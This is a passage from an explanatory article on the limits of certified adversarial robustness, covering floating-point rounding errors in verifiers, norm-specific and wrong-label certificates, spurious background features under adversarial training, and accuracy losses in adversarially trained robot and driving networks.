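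Murray's method is also much faster than computing with exact fractions. It computes the CIFAR-10 bounds in about 20 seconds by using double precision and tracking the rounding error. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the certified accuracy of ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, fell from 41.26% in double precision to 0.02% in single precision. ERAN's figures are for a smaller set of input changes than Murray's.

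Lower precision is a more serious problem. Murray found certificates based on real arithmetic that were false in 16-bit arithmetic, at radii of up to about 0.009. At that precision, the new method certified nothing. The theory doesn't yet cover accelerators that multiply in 16 bits and add in 32.

Other remedies have their own costs:

- **A safety margin.** One could verify a network at ε = 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the verifier's error may be much larger than the margin in some networks.
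- **Exact solvers.** These remove rounding from the proof, but they are probably slow on networks, and the result holds only if the deployed network also calculates exactly.
- **A fixed environment.** Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows the precision, rounding and order of the deployed program. A new library, processor or batch size may then require a new proof.
- **Fixed-point arithmetic.** Computers add whole numbers exactly in any order, as long as the total fits in the format. Designers have to restrict the network to coarser values, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less.

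If weights and activations are coarse enough, rounding can remove the error in a floating-point program's answer. Suppose every weight and activation is a multiple of some fixed step, so that every exact total is a multiple of 0.01. If every program's answer is within 0.004 of the exact total, rounding the answer to the nearest 0.01 recovers that total.

### Other changes and wrong labels

Even when the arithmetic is correct, a certificate covers only one norm and one radius. Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ shrinks the radius drastically, and the reverse conversion also loses a lot. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, because it doesn't cover a larger change to a single colour value. Small shifts and rotations of a picture usually fall outside both kinds of certificate.

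The certified label may also be wrong. On CIFAR-10, the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues certified 46.12% of test images as robust, but the network classified only 35.95% both robustly and correctly. More than a fifth of the certificates therefore guarantee that a wrong answer will stay the same. On MNIST the figures are 95.74% and 95.40%, so very few certificates apply to wrong answers.

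### Backgrounds and other unreliable cues

A certificate around a test picture also doesn't cover pictures taken elsewhere. In 2022 Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argued in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a network perform worse on such pictures by making it rely more on spurious features, such as a background that usually accompanies an object.

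Their theory concerns linear regression, where an attack of size ε can shift the prediction by ε times the dual norm of the weights. Suppose a core feature determines the answer and a spurious feature happens to equal it in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each, and its training predictions are the same. The most that an attacker can shift them is:

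| Attack | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | 0.50ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

If a model uses both the core and the spurious feature, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between them. Adversarial training therefore favours using the spurious feature, even though that feature will fail once its coincidental correlation with the label ends. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget, so splitting the weight between them doesn't help. However, if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives the same predictions and limits the ℓ∞ shift to ε/3.

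Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two sizes of ResNet, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and five attack limits for each. One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto new backgrounds, either from pictures of the same class or from random ones. The accuracy a network loses with random backgrounds measures how much it depends on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks lost more than an ordinary network of the same size, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. For a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 limit of 5, random backgrounds removed 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

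In a second test, they retrained the last layer of each network to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks did. The evidence is good for ℓ2 training but weak for ℓ∞ training, where five or six out of ten could easily be chance.

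A third comparison used photographs from outside ImageNet. Robust networks lost accuracy on pictures with blur, noise and similar distortions in proportion to their lower ImageNet accuracy, but they lost more than that on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places. ObjectNet varies viewpoint and rotation as well as background, so this result can't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

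A spurious cue can also inflate measured robustness. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures from five classes red and most from the other five green, then trained ordinary networks on them. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack on test pictures with the same tints. That gain would disappear wherever the colours no longer matched the classes.

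### Robots with robust networks

A robot acts on a long series of predictions, so a small loss of accuracy can ruin a whole task. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani et al., 2021) tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network used camera images to recognize the hand gestures that started and stopped the following, and another turned distance readings from a laser scanner into movements. Each version went through seven standard scenarios, such as driving around a table or through a narrow hallway.

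They trained the gesture network with single-step attacks that could change each colour value by 0, 1 or 2 steps out of 255. It misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures respectively. For the movement network they used interval bounds to enforce a safety rule, that the robot must not drive forward when something is within 20 centimetres in front of it. Stricter levels applied the rule to more combinations of readings:

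| Training of the movement network | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attack on its readings could make it choose to drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The networks with a safety level were immune to this attack. Which type is better depends on how likely an attack is. The scenarios did not include any attacks.

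Part of the damage probably comes from the training rather than from robustness itself. Lechner and colleagues adjusted only the last few layers of the gesture network, so most of it remained an ordinary, fragile network. At a limit of 2 steps, its accuracy under attack was 32.5% even on the training pictures, no better than guessing among three classes. The strictest movement network also fitted only 57.3% of its training data. Each network was tested in seven scenarios, so the difference between levels 1 and 2 could be luck, but the complete failure at level 3 is clear.

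In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether better methods would change the conclusion. They trained 456 models on three tasks and tried larger networks, vision transformers, smooth activations, more weight decay and training with perturbed weights. These methods improved the balance between accuracy and robustness by single-digit amounts, but adversarial training reduced accuracy by about ten times as much.

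One task was steering a simulated car by camera. The researchers trained the networks on summer and winter drives with attack limits from 0 to 8 steps, then counted how often the car left the road in 100 runs for each of four conditions. The larger convolutional network and the transformer performed best under strong adversarial training, but at the higher limits no network drove safely, even in summer and winter. None of the adversarially trained networks drove safely in autumn or at night, which were missing from the training data.

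Training recipes from image benchmarks transferred only partly to driving. The smooth activation SiLU, which had raised robust accuracy on ImageNet, led to worse driving, and more weight decay helped only at low attack limits. None of the five methods used large sets of generated training images, which have since produced some of the biggest gains on CIFAR-10, so the size of the accuracy loss may be out of date.
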